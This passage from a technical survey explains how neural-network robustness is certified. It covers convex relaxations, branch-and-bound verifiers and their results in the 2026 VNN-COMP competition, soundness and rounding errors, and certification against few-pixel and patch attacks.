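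Geometrically, the condition turns each variable into an arrow, and the variable's value is the arrow's component along a fixed direction. A neuron's output can be at most (z + ‖z‖)/2, where ‖z‖ is the length of the arrow for z. If that arrow lies along the fixed direction, its length is |z| and the limit is exactly ReLU(z). The limit gets looser as the arrow tilts away from that direction. The neurons are linked because their arrows are all built from the same input arrows. For example, ‖x1 + x2‖² + ‖x1 − x2‖² always equals 2‖x1‖² + 2‖x2‖², so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both have very long arrows.

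The triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite program for one neuron but looser for many. Raghunathan and colleagues prove the reversal for a layer of m neurons and d inputs with random weights of +1 or −1, where each input ranges from −1 to 1 and the output is the sum of all the neurons. The linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only like m√d + d√m. For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, that is at least 196,000 against roughly 32,000.

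The method is computationally demanding because P has 1,285 rows and columns for a network of that size. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) keeps the triangles and adds only selected products. Each selected product xy gets four linear inequalities from the ranges of x and y, and the condition (xy)² ≤ x²·y², which a second-order cone program can handle. The baseline setting adds at most 32 products per hidden layer and favours unstable neurons with wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin.

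On the two-input network, the methods compare as follows. The semidefinite figure is 1 + 2/√3 and treats the stable neuron exactly.

| Method | What it records | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | each neuron's range | 3 |
| Linear bounds | one upper and one lower line per neuron | 2.5 |
| Triangle linear program | both lower edges and the upper edge | 2.5 |
| Second-order cone program | triangles and selected products | at most 2.5 |
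| Semidefinite program | products of all pairs | 2.15 |
| True maximum | | 2 |

### Three relaxations on one MNIST network

Grad-NN is an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons. Its training limited how quickly its scores can change with the input but used none of the three relaxations compared here. Raghunathan and colleagues, Maleki and colleagues, and Maleki and Adibi, in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), each verified it at an L∞ distance of 0.1.

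| Share of images | Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | Maleki and Adibi, February 2026 | Maleki and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by linear program | 3% | 42% | 12.31% |
| Certified by second-order cone program | – | – | 52.31% |
| Certified by semidefinite program | 80% | 88% | 86.15% |
| Attack failed | 85% | 90% | 90% |

The last row gives an upper limit on the share of images that are truly robust. In the October comparison, the semidefinite program leaves less than 4 percentage points undecided, while the linear program leaves almost 78.

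The October percentages correspond to 8, 34 and 56 images out of 65, so the sample was probably 65 images. Each image would then count for 1.5 points. The attack's 90% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 65 and probably comes from another sample. The 2018 figures come from 1,000 images. Sampling alone can't explain why the linear program certified 3% in one paper and 42% in another, so the implementations or the exact regions must have differed. The semidefinite results are much more consistent.

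On the same 6-core processor, the second-order cone program took an average of 0.31 minutes per image and the semidefinite program took 328.98 minutes, or about five and a half hours. The February paper reports the same time for the semidefinite program, which Maleki and Adibi break down as about 35 minutes for each wrong class, with up to nine classes to check. But another table in that paper lists 31 to 38 seconds per class for the same program, and Raghunathan and colleagues reported about 25 minutes per image on a 4-core processor in 2018. The second-order cone program is clearly much faster, but the thousandfold ratio is doubtful, and using the 2018 time would reduce it to about 80.

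The linear program does badly on Grad-NN because 75% of the hidden neurons switch between active and inactive within the ball around a typical image. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a network of the same shape whose training favoured the linear program. Only 20% of that network's neurons switch, and the linear program certified 78% of images, close to the semidefinite program's 80%. On a third network, which had four layers and was trained on adversarial examples, the linear program certified no images and the semidefinite program certified 82%.

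### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN and similar methods only approximate the triangle linear program, so researchers had reason to hope that solving it exactly could give much tighter bounds. Salman and colleagues investigated this possibility in theory and then in a very large experiment.

One family of methods relaxes each activation function and solves the resulting problem. Another uses a dual problem, which penalizes violations of each neuron's equation, and searches for the penalty weights that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and other common activation functions, the best possible bound is the same for both families, even though the second can start from the original network without relaxing it. For ReLU networks, this bound is the value of the triangle linear program. No method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a tighter bound from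 the same neuron ranges. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

To measure the barrier, they also needed the tightest ranges that triangles can give for every neuron, which takes two linear programs per neuron for each image. They used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve about 100 million of these programs, which took more than 22 years of processor time in total. These are their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as shares of test images:

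| Training | ε | Wrong, or broken by an attack | Not certified by an exact solver in one hour | Not certified by the best triangle program | Not certified by a cheap linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To suit linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Solving the triangle program exactly left 65%, 82% and 78% of the gap between the fast bound and the attack. The exact solver's results show that this remaining gap comes mainly from loose bounds, though weak attacks could account for part of it. On the second network, the best triangle program and the attack together left 45.7% of all test images undecided, and the exact solver certified well over half of those.

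Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest certifiable ε on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful attack was typically 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest ε they could certify. They note that the barrier matters less for networks whose training makes them easy to bound.

### Constraints on several values at once

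The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function separately. The semidefinite program avoids it by using products of neuron values. Relating a neuron's output to several earlier values at once also avoids it and takes less computation. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. But x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, and adding this inequality gives the exact bound of 1.

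The same neuron appears in the two-input network, so the same inequality works there:

f ≤ (x1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 1 + x1 ≤ 2

The triangle cannot express this constraint because it relates the neuron's output only to the difference x1 − x2, not to x2 itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses constraints on one neuron and all its inputs. Its fast algorithm did better on benchmark networks than any method restricted to triangles could.

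Other methods, such as k-ReLU, bound the joint outputs of up to k unstable neurons. Grouping neurons doesn't help in the maximum example because only one is unstable, so k-ReLU gives the same limit of 1.5 as the triangle relaxation for any k.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by some ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. With multi-neuron relaxations, this holds for every piecewise linear function of one input. The difference is larger with two inputs. Mao and colleagues report that the triangle relaxation can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. They also report that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Their general construction isn't practical,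 because it uses the exact bounds that a verifier is trying to find.

Multi-neuron relaxations also have a limit when the network is fixed, as it usually is for a verifier. Mao and colleagues construct a layer with two neurons that can output (2,0) or (0,2), but never (1,1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1,1), their midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, where u1 and u2 are the layer's outputs. The true minimum is 1, but a relaxation that treats each layer separately has to allow (1,1), where the value is 0. Scaling up the network's output makes the error arbitrarily large.

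Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. Even if a relaxation handles 99% of a network's layers jointly and perfectly, Mao and colleagues can add layers that pass their values on unchanged until the two critical parts are too far apart for the relaxation to cover both at once. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing that is as hard as the original problem. They formalised all these proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. They proved that every fixed relaxation is inexact for some networks, not that such networks are common. The practical remedy is to split the region into cases and bound each one.

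### Trying cheap verifiers first

If one sound verifier certifies an image, nothing is gained by running a slower one. Maleki and Adibi therefore run the linear program on every image and the semidefinite program only on those that remain. For N images, of which the linear program certifies S, the total cost is

N·T₁ + (N − S)·T₂

where T₁ and T₂ are the average times per image of the cheap and the expensive verifier. When T₁ is negligible, the share of time saved equals the share of images that the cheap verifier certifies.

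On Grad-NN, the linear program certified 42% of images, and the average time fell by 42%, from 328.98 to 190.8 minutes. On the network whose training favoured the linear program, it certified 82% of images, and the time fell by 82%. Maleki and Adibi increased these time reductions to 66% and 89.5%, respectively, by first running a semidefinite program with some of its constraints removed. The share of certified images stayed at 88% in every case.

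These times match the formula almost to the last digit, so Maleki and Adibi probably calculated them from averages rather than timing complete runs. The calculation assumes that the images left over take no longer than the rest. If they take longer, the real savings are smaller.

A cascade can also certify more images than its tightest verifier alone. In one test, the semidefinite program certified 22% of images and the cascade certified 36%, because the semidefinite solver sometimes failed to converge on images that the linear program could certify.

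Maleki and colleagues apply the same idea to each of the nine wrong classes separately. Their cascade tries the linear, second-order cone and semidefinite programs on each class in turn. When one class needs a slower program, the cascade can still use a faster one for the other eight. If even the semidefinite program fails on one class, the cascade stops, since it can no longer certify the image. On Grad-NN, the cascade took 70.61 minutes per image, or 45.06 with a reduced semidefinite program, and certified the same 86.15% of images.

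### Why a larger ball loosens every bound

In the first layer, a neuron with weights w and constant b takes values over an L∞ ball between

w·c + b − ε‖w‖₁ and w·c + b + ε‖w‖₁

where c is the centre. The neuron becomes unstable once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the size of its value at the centre. For a neuron with the value 3 at the centre and weights whose absolute values add up to 20, the range is 1 to 5 at ε = 0.1. The neuron is stable and the triangle program treats it exactly. At ε = 0.2 the range is −1 to 7, and at 0.3 it is −3 to 9. The triangle's largest error, at z = 0, is −u·l/(u − l), which is 0.875 at ε = 0.2 and 2.25 at ε = 0.3. Increasing ε by half makes the error more than two and a half times as large.

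The semidefinite program's limit also gets looser as the input ranges widen, because the arrows can tilt further from the fixed direction. If the inputs of the two-input network range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, both neurons become unstable. The true maximum is still 2, but the interval limit rises from 3 to 4, the triangle's from 2.5 to 3 and the semidefinite program's from 2.15 to 2.41.

As with intervals, the errors compound in deeper networks. Loose early ranges make more later neurons appear unstable and give each of them a larger triangle. Measurements by Salman and colleagues are consistent with this. In networks with 100 neurons per layer, trained on adversarial examples, the largest ε that the best triangle program could certify was typically 33% below the smallest successful attack when the network had two hidden layers, and 64% below it when the network had nine.

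A method can stop certifying images while most of them are still robust. Maleki and colleagues found that when ε increased from 0.1 to 0.12 on Grad-NN, the share of images certified by the second-order cone program fell from 52.31% to 13.85%, and the share certified by the linear program fell from 12.31% to zero. Maleki and Adibi, using their own sample, still certified 68% of images at ε = 0.2 with a cascade ending in a semidefinite program.

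Maleki and colleagues found a similar drop on a small convolutional network trained for ε = 0.1. At that distance, the second-order cone program certified 94.33% of 300 images and an attack failed on 94.67%, so almost none were undecided. At 0.15, the program certified 8% and the attack failed on 32%. α,β-CROWN, which splits unstable neurons into cases when its bounds are too loose, ran out of memory at 0.15 on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

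## Branch and bound in the 2026 verification competition

When a single bound over the whole ball is too loose to settle a claim, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The best-performing verifiers in VNN-COMP combine this method with linear bounds computed on graphics processors (GPUs). One of them, α,β-CROWN, has won every year since 2021.

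### Splitting on a neuron

To certify an image, α,β-CROWN needs a negative upper bound on the margin of each wrong class. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Bound the margin over the whole ball with linear formulas, adjusting the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line by gradient descent to tighten the bound. If the bound is negative, the claim holds.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
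3. Bound the margin in each subproblem. The chosen neuron is now exactly linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
4. Drop every subproblem whose bound is negative, and split the others on further neurons.
5. Stop when no subproblem is left, when a real counterexample turns up, or when time runs out.

A single split is enough to prove that the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) never outputs more than 2.2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Linear bounds over the whole square gave an upper bound of 2.5.

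| Subproblem | Formula that bounds f | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second neuron active (x1 − x2 ≥ 0) | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Second neuron inactive (x1 − x2 ≤ 0) | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Both subproblems have an upper bound of exactly 2, which proves the claim. Splitting the range of x2 instead took five strips with interval bounds.

Branch and bound is practical on larger networks only because bounds settle most subproblems early. If a network has 100 unstable neurons and a bound settles one subproblem after ten splits, that bound covers up to 2^90 activation patterns. The choice of which neuron to split therefore matters a great deal.

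### Multipliers, cutting planes and clipping

In the table above, each formula applies to only half of the square, but the bound is the formula's largest value over the whole square. That did no harm here, but it often does. For example, suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z, with z between −1 and 1. On the active side the expression reduces to z, whose smallest value over the full range is −1, even though z is never negative on that side.

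α,β-CROWN brings the missing condition into the bound with a multiplier β. Because z is at least 0 on the active side, subtracting β·z from the formula can only lower it, for any β that is at least 0. The smallest value of z − β·z is therefore still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the formula becomes 0, which is the exact answer. In a real network, each split neuron gets its own multiplier, and gradient descent searches for good values of all the multipliers and slopes together. Every allowed value gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

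Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the multipliers let a verifier use matrix multiplications instead of solving a linear program for every subproblem, so a GPU can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that excludes part of the relaxation without excluding any real solution. The inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowered the tiny network's bound from 2.5 to 2, is an example. Others come from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 8 both active. If a3 and a8 are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, then a3 + a8 ≤ 1 holds for every possible counterexample, and the verifier can use this inequality in all the remaining subproblems. NeuralSAT,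 from George Mason University, records such conflicts as logical rules instead, a technique it takes from solvers for Boolean formulas.

A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, discards inputs that a bound has already settled. On the tiny network, the first formula, 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, exceeds 2.2 only where x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is above 0.4. Any counterexample must lie in that corner, which is 12% of the square. Within it, x1 − x2 runs only from −0.2 to 0.6, so the unstable neuron gets a smaller triangle and the new bound is

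f ≤ 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.15 ≤ 2.15

This proves the claim without any split. In Kaulen et al., the developers of α,β-CROWN report that clipping can cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

### Results in 2026

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Thirteen verifiers took part, and these are the results of five of them, from Ladner and colleagues:

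| Verifier | Proved | Violations found | Total settled | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

SuperSimple, which never splits, found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate verifiers therefore add mostly proofs.

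The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of branching. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, while the other four had one. For several image benchmarks, the proposers had also removed the instances that simple linear bounds could prove, so SuperSimple had little chance of proving the rest. On benchmarks without this filtering, it sometimes did nearly as well as the winner. On a malware-classification benchmark, it settled 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

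Vibecheck took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". Vibecheck tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, beat it on two and did worse on nine. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, a verifier that Bak first built years ago, which settled 1,378 instances and came eleventh.

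### What the instances cover

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular instances, but this doesn't mean that it can certify 94% of networks, or 94% of images. About a third of the instances take one image and ask whether small changes to its pixels can alter the result. Nearly another third come from a single text benchmark, safeNLP. The rest concern aircraft advisories, controllers, power grids and databases, among other things, or are synthetic tests. Time limits range from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes.

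Most of the networks are small by current standards:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
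| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Today's language models are transformers with billions of parameters. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Their developers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced one standard type of layer with another. The perturbation balls are also small, with an ε of 1/255, or one brightness step per pixel. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided.

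The percentages also depend on how proposers select instances. They drew the transformer instances only from images where a strong attack had failed and simple bounds were not enough to certify the network. A score of 123 out of 200 is therefore weak evidence about the share of ordinary test images that α,β-CROWN could certify on the same networks.

### What makes an instance slow

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the stability properties of the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. VGGNet16 has half a million times as many, yet four verifiers proved at least 15 of its 18 properties, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The traffic-sign networks restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1, so they take little computation to run, but no verifier proved any of their properties.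 α,β-CROWN settled 36 of the traffic-sign instances, and all were violations.

Unstable neurons matter more directly, because each one loosens the bounds and adds a possible split. On the benchmark built with ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96 true properties, while SuperSimple, which cannot split, proved 28.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain why verifiers time out. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, compared several measures of difficulty with the timeouts of five verifiers. One measure estimates how many input coordinates the margin depends on. When this number was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. Splitting can isolate the cause quickly when the margin depends on a few inputs. One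 set of image instances included seven that at most two verifiers could prove. The margins of all seven depended on more than 1,000 coordinates.

Memory is another limit. In tests by Maleki and colleagues, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte GPU. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to relieve the problem by spreading the work over two GPUs.

The first, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU half of every weight matrix and half of the calculation. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, this cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, computing some of the neuron ranges would have required constant communication between the GPUs, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for those. The bounds were still sound, but on a six-layer MNIST network they moved by as much as 792, which made them far too loose to be useful.

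The second approach, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of the weights and fetches the other half just before using it. The bounds are exactly the same as on one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks as long as the verifier only computed bounds.

In branch and bound, sharing the weights saved no memory. The weights of the six-layer MNIST network take up 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes α take up about 1.5 gigabytes, because every subproblem needs its own. Peak memory was 212 megabytes with 512 subproblems at a time and 1,537 megabytes with 4,096, or roughly 0.4 megabytes per subproblem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among the GPUs. They used only two GPUs, so it is unknown how well either approach works with more.

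More memory lets a verifier process more subproblems at once, but doesn't reduce the number it has to process. If each extra split doubles the number of subproblems, a second GPU allows at most one more level of splitting in the same time. Running time therefore remains a problem even for networks trained to be easier to certify. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 instances.

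### Wrong answers and how they come to light

A verifier in the competition gets 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "don't know" and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They can therefore catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample or someone already knows the answer.

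The error counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 errors because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench.

A low error count is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and counted only two errors. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN came next with 123. ACT's perfect result is doubtful because on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. No other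 verifier found a counterexample to ACT's answers on the transformers, but the proposers had already removed the instances with known adversarial examples.

SoundnessBench addresses this problem with planted counterexamples. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT seven and SuperSimple's attack none. α,β-CROWN settled 59 instances correctly, but it got the remaining one wrong, its only error in the regular track, and the penalty put it behind Vibecheck on this benchmark.

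Troxell and colleagues take the opposite approach and build networks that are robust by design, so that any reported violation is an error. One design uses pairs of neurons with the values

z1 = γ + w·(x − c) and z2 = γ − w·(x − c)

where c is the centre of the ball and γ is a positive number. The two values always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network takes the larger value in each pair and uses the smallest of these results as the right class's score. All other classes score 0, so the right class always wins. But if γ is less than ε‖w‖₁, both neurons are unstable, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to output 0 at once. With ten minutes per instance and no GPU, PyRAT proved all 14 instances of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six, Marabou two and nnenum none.

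Tests with known violations exposed a more serious problem in a popular open-source verifier, which Troxell and colleagues leave unnamed. In one mode, the program checked each incorrect class in turn but returned only the result for the last. If an earlier class could outscore the correct one but the last could not, the program would report the image as robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

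### Tolerance and rounding

Some wrong answers come from rounding rather than faulty logic. Troxell and colleagues computed the exact distance at which certain networks change their prediction and set ε to 99.9% of it. Several verifiers reported violations, although none exist within ε.

The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. A property can be true for the original ball and false for a slightly larger one, so one verifier could prove the property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

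Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a verifier that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference software also rounds its numbers and could be wrong about a borderline case.

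The network in use also differs from the network in a proof because of rounding. Computers round after every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(|x| + 1). SoftSign never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the program, even though it is correct for the mathematical function.

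One remedy is to verify the program itself, with tools made for ordinary software. The same paper tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Another remedy is to allow for rounding in the bounds, which PyRAT's developers say it does when it runs on a CPU.

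### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier that reports "proved" usually gives no comparable evidence, so users have to trust thousands of lines of code. With proof production, the verifier would output a record of its argument for a separate, simpler program to check.

For the tiny network, the record would contain the split on x1 − x2 and the two formulas 2·x1 and x1 + x2. For a larger network, it could list the final subproblems with the slopes and multipliers used for each. Finding good slopes and multipliers is the hard part. Computing the bound from them takes only a fixed series of additions and multiplications, which a checker could repeat in exact fractions. The checker would also have to confirm that the subproblems together cover the whole ball. These checks would prevent a mistake in the search, such as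 returning only the last case's result, from producing a false certificate.

These records could be very long. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, ten rounds of splitting produced almost 50,000 subproblems. A checker that loads the network through the same faulty library as the verifier would repeat the library's mistakes, and a proof in exact fractions would still cover only the network as it would behave without rounding. The competition doesn't require proofs yet. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal and cite three research projects on producing them, including one by NeuralSAT's developers.

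## Few-pixel changes, patches and reworded sentences

An L∞ ball around an image is a single box, so a verifier can bound the network's outputs over it in one pass and split the box only if the bound is too loose. If an attacker can instead repaint any five pixels, put a sticker anywhere on a traffic sign, or replace words with synonyms, the possible inputs form many separate pieces. Checking every piece can take longer than a lifetime, while a box around all of them usually contains many inputs that the attacker cannot produce.

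### Counting the pieces

In a few-pixel attack, the attacker picks up to t pixels and gives each one any value. Every choice of t pixels defines its own continuous region, a t-dimensional box in which those pixels range from black to white while the rest of the image stays fixed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the number of boxes is C(784, t):

| Pixels changed | Boxes to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
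| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80 million |
| 4 | 15.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | 316 trillion |

At one millisecond per box, checking every choice of five pixels would take 77 years for a single image.

The number of reworded sentences grows in a similar way. If a sentence has 20 words and the attacker can replace each with any of five substitutes, every position has six options, including the original word. That gives 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 × 10^15. Each version is a single input that can be checked by running the network on it, but checking them all at a million per second would take about 116 years.

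A single box around all the few-pixel attacks is useless for certification. Every pixel takes every possible value in some attack, so the smallest box that contains them all is the entire input space, and no classifier that predicts more than one class is robust across all of it.

### Covering many pixel sets with fewer, larger ones

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, reduce the number of checks by verifying larger sets of pixels. If no change to pixels 1, 2 and 3 together alters the prediction, no change to pixels 1 and 2 alone does. They choose the larger sets using covering designs, which are collections of sets such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one set in the collection.

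Suppose an image has seven pixels and the attacker can change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain all of them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

If the verifier proves all seven triples safe, it finishes in seven checks. If it fails on {1,2,3}, it checks the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} separately, for a total of ten.

The potential saving is much larger on a real image. A set of 100 pixels contains 75 million sets of five, so about 32,000 sets of 100 would be enough if they never overlapped. In practice they overlap, so real coverings need more. Larger sets are harder to verify, because the box for a set of 100 pixels lets all 100 change at once, even though the attacker can change only five.

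The verifier that Shapira and colleagues built, Calzone, looks for the best compromise. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, describe its procedure:

1. Sample pixel sets of each size, and measure how often an ordinary box verifier proves them safe and how long it takes.
2. Use these measurements to choose the set sizes with the lowest expected total time.
3. Cover the image with sets of the first size and try to verify each one.
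4. Cover every set that fails with smaller sets, and repeat.
5. If a set of exactly t pixels fails, give it to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds a real counterexample.

Shapira and colleagues tested Calzone on changes to up to five pixels. It typically finished within a few minutes, and within a few hours on the hardest images.

Its successor, CoVerD, allows sets of different sizes in the same covering. It starts from an efficient covering of a larger collection of points and keeps only the parts that fall on the image. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the resulting set sizes, so CoVerD can compare candidate coverings without building them. It then generates the chosen covering piece by piece, because the original may not fit in memory.

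### Bounding every choice of pixels at once

Linear bounds offer a shortcut that doesn't require listing any pixel sets. Suppose a linear formula bounds a wrong class's margin from above, and that its value at the original image is −2. The image has eight pixels, and the most that each can add to the formula is

1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

If all eight pixels could change, the bound would rise to 2.2 and the proof would fail. An attacker who can change only two pixels can add at most 1.0 + 0.9, so this one sum shows that the margin stays below zero for all 28 pairs. The software library behind α,β-CROWN uses this rule for few-pixel attacks.

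The formula is hard to obtain. The verifier needs a range for every neuron before it can relax the ReLUs, and it computes each range by picking the worst pixels for that neuron alone. One neuron may reach its limit only if pixels 1 and 2 change, and another only if pixels 3 and 4 change. The relaxation allows both neurons to reach their limits at once, although no two-pixel attack can do this. Deng and colleagues note that bounds over the whole attack set become too loose as the number of pixels grows.

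Their verifier, FocusBranch, therefore splits the attack set by which pixels the attacker changes. If the bound over the whole set fails, it can create 784 cases, each assuming that one particular pixel is changed. It splits each failing case again by naming another pixel. In a five-pixel attack, a bound that settles a case with two named pixels covers all 79 million choices of the other three. FocusBranch calls an exact solver only when a case has all five pixels named and its bound still fails.

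FocusBranch can also start with a covering design, and it samples cases to predict which plan will be faster. On one network with 70 candidate images, the combination proved 61 safe from five-pixel attacks, compared with 49 for naming pixels alone and 56 for covering designs alone.

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with a version of CoVerD that uses the linear shortcut on each set in its covering. These are the results on eleven networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Each network had between 384 and 4,504 neurons and classified 100 images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image:

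| Pixels changed | Images with no known attack | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD certified only 100 images against five-pixel changes, although its developers had allowed it five hours per image in their own tests. FocusBranch certified 85% of all 1,100 images against three-pixel changes, 58% against five and 33% against six.

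FocusBranch's successful five-pixel proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end GPUs. The number of pixel sets grows about four-million-fold from three pixels to six, but on one MNIST network the average proof time grew only from 9 to 131 seconds. That average leaves out the images on which FocusBranch failed, so it understates the growth. Even so, the number of sets is a poor predictor of running time, because a good bound can verify millions of sets at once.

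Larger networks are still difficult to certify. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, Deng and colleagues tried only three-pixel attacks, because the bounds were already so loose that FocusBranch relied heavily on the exact solver. FocusBranch proved robustness for eight of nine candidate images, in an average of 13 minutes each.

### Patches

A patch attack changes a block of neighbouring pixels, as a sticker or graffiti would. A 5-by-5 patch on an MNIST image has only 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions, whereas there are about 10^47 ways to choose any 25 pixels. A verifier can therefore check each position in turn, bounding the network's outputs over a box in which the 25 covered pixels take any value and the others stay fixed. The bounds may still be loose, since all 25 pixels can change at once.

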